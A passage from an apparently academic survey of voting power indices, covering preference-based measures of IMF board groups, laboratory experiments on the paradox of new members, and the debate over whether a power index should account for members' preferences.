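This also explains the result for the United States. If the other directors voted by tossing fair coins, their yes votes would average about 41 percent of all votes, near the middle of the range in which the United States decides a simple majority vote. With Pogorelskiy's probabilities, they average about 25 percent, because most groups nearly always vote no. The US chance of being decisive therefore falls from 64 to 14 percent.

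The same mechanism may have put the Netherlands' group first at 85 percent. By Pogorelskiy's figures, it is one of eleven groups that rarely vote yes. Even if every director outside the eleven votes yes, the United States can be decisive at that threshold only if at least six of the eleven do too. The Netherlands' group can be decisive with yes votes from only five of the other ten, because its own unlikely yes vote is not among those needed. The index therefore tends to favour large groups that rarely vote yes.

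The choice of index can reverse the apparent effect of a reform. The 2008 agreement raised China's probability of being decisive by 4.3 percent according to the classical index, but lowered it by 2.5 percent according to the preference-based index. Without recorded disagreements on the Board, we can't directly check which figure is more accurate, but the link between group size and voting no is a good reason to distrust the second.

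Woods and Lombardi (2005), in *Effective representation and the role of coalitions within the IMF*, studied informal alliances between countries in different groups and why some groups have more influence than expected from their votes. They did not turn these observations into an index. Their approach can identify alliances that do not appear in trade statistics, but it cannot measure how much influence each country gains from them.

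### Laboratory committees

Experimenters can give each participant a set number of votes and exclude most other sources of influence. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, supervised participants with blocks of votes negotiated in online chat rooms. The researchers chose the participants and set up the chat rooms so that vote trading would be the main political force. Two standard power indices reflected the participants' voting power, while other indices and their vote shares did not.

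This shows that people can recognise and use the opportunities a voting rule gives them, even when these don't match their vote shares. The experiment tried to remove influences such as long-standing alliances, so it is not evidence that the same indices describe a board whose members have them.

Laboratory experiments are also well suited to testing the paradox of new members. Suppose three people have 3, 2 and 2 votes and need 5 to agree on how to divide a sum of money. Nothing can pass without the first person. If a fourth person joins with one vote and the threshold stays at 5, the two people with 2 votes each can pass a proposal with the newcomer's support. Each of those two has a smaller share of the votes than before, 25 percent instead of 28.6, but a higher Penrose-Banzhaf index, which rises from 1/4 to 3/8, and a higher Shapley-Shubik index, which rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

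Maria Montero, Martin Sefton and Ping Zhang published an experiment on such enlargements in 2008. Michalis Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton published another in 2010, using a standard model in which members take turns proposing how to divide a budget. Both experiments produced the paradox, with an original member earning more after the committee grew. The effect therefore occurs in actual bargaining as well as in the indices, at least when members bargain over money.

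Payoffs from dividing money are closer to Felsenthal and Machover's P-power than to influence over a decision that affects everyone. One could test such influence by letting people buy votes. Suppose an outsider knows nothing about the members' opinions and will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails. Felsenthal and Machover point out that controlling how member $i$ votes raises the outsider's expected payoff by £$\psi_i$ million. In the 6-5-3 committee, control of any one member is therefore worth up to £500,000 to the outsider, whether that member has six votes or three.

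Such an experiment would test whether people understand the value of a vote, but not whether real committee members vote independently, because the experimenter would have decided in advance whether votes were independent. Pogorelskiy cites a 2009 experiment that supports the idea that people's preferences about partners affect which coalitions they form. Vote counts may therefore predict bargaining well when participants have no reason to prefer one partner to another, but less well otherwise.

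Napel and Weber (2014), in *Mostly Sunny*, argued that power indices left open both empirical questions and questions about which rules are desirable. One of the longest disputes is whether a measure of power should account for preferences.

### Do preferences belong in a power index?

Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued in 1999 that researchers should stop applying power indices to the EU. The indices count votes in the Council, but the Commission writes the proposals and the European Parliament can change them. A government whose views are close to the Commission's may get the law it wants without being decisive. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, they wrote that the neglect of institutions was enough reason to consider this research programme a failure.

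They also objected that treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. The two classical indices differ in this way, since one treats every voting pattern as equally likely and the other treats every number of yes votes as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover reply that individual patterns are the natural choice because they cannot be divided further. This supports using independence as a convention, but it does not make independence a more realistic assumption.

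On institutions, Felsenthal and Machover reply that one can combine the rules of several bodies into a single, more complex rule and calculate power under it. *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) called for a unified approach to a priori and actual power. A combined rule can show that a proposal needs the approval of both the Council and the Parliament, but it does not by itself show what the Commission will propose when it expects opposition.

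Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler defended preference-free indices in 2005 on different grounds. They understood power as an ability, which people can have whether or not they want to use it. A government that could block a loan has that power even if it supports the loan. Using a measure that changed with the government's preferences would confuse what it can do with what it wants to do.

In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén replied that rules for strategic interaction require an analysis of that interaction. Suppose a chair without a vote proposes an amount of spending, and three members decide by majority whether to accept it. If they reject it, spending is zero. The members' ideal amounts are 2, 5 and 9 million, and each accepts any amount at least as close to their ideal as zero is. The chair wants to spend 10 million.

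The first member would accept up to 4 million, the second up to 10 million and the third up to 18 million. The chair therefore proposes 10 million and wins with the support of the second and third members. If the second member's ideal amount fell to 4 million, the chair could get no more than 8 million. A small change in the first member's ideal amount would not change the result. Counting votes gives the three members equal power and the chair none, although the chair's right to make the proposal affects the result.

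Braham and Holler's distinction still matters here, because the second member's advantage comes from having an ideal between those of the other two, not from any special right. But one can analyse how the chair and the members respond to each other without assuming that a particular member is always in the middle. Averaging over all possible ideals again makes the three members equal, while the chair keeps the power that comes from proposing.

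Similarly, the influence index uses members' rankings to find the winner under each voting rule, but averages over all possible rankings rather than using those of actual governments. The indices of Aleskerov and colleagues, by contrast, use estimates of which actual governments are likely to vote together. Objections to using current alliances when designing a voting rule therefore apply to their method, but not to every method that includes preferences.

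Felsenthal and Machover propose a useful test for measures of actual power. Without any information about preferences or relationships, such a measure should give the same result as a valid a priori measure. They report that a 1999 measure of strategic power turned out to generalise Penrose's index, although its inventors had not intended this. Pogorelskiy's index also becomes the Penrose-Banzhaf index when every coalition has weight one. But if all $l$ members of a group trade equally, the weights are about $1/(l-1)$, so a group of 22 countries votes yes only 2.4 percent of the time, even though its trade gives no reason to expect disagreement.
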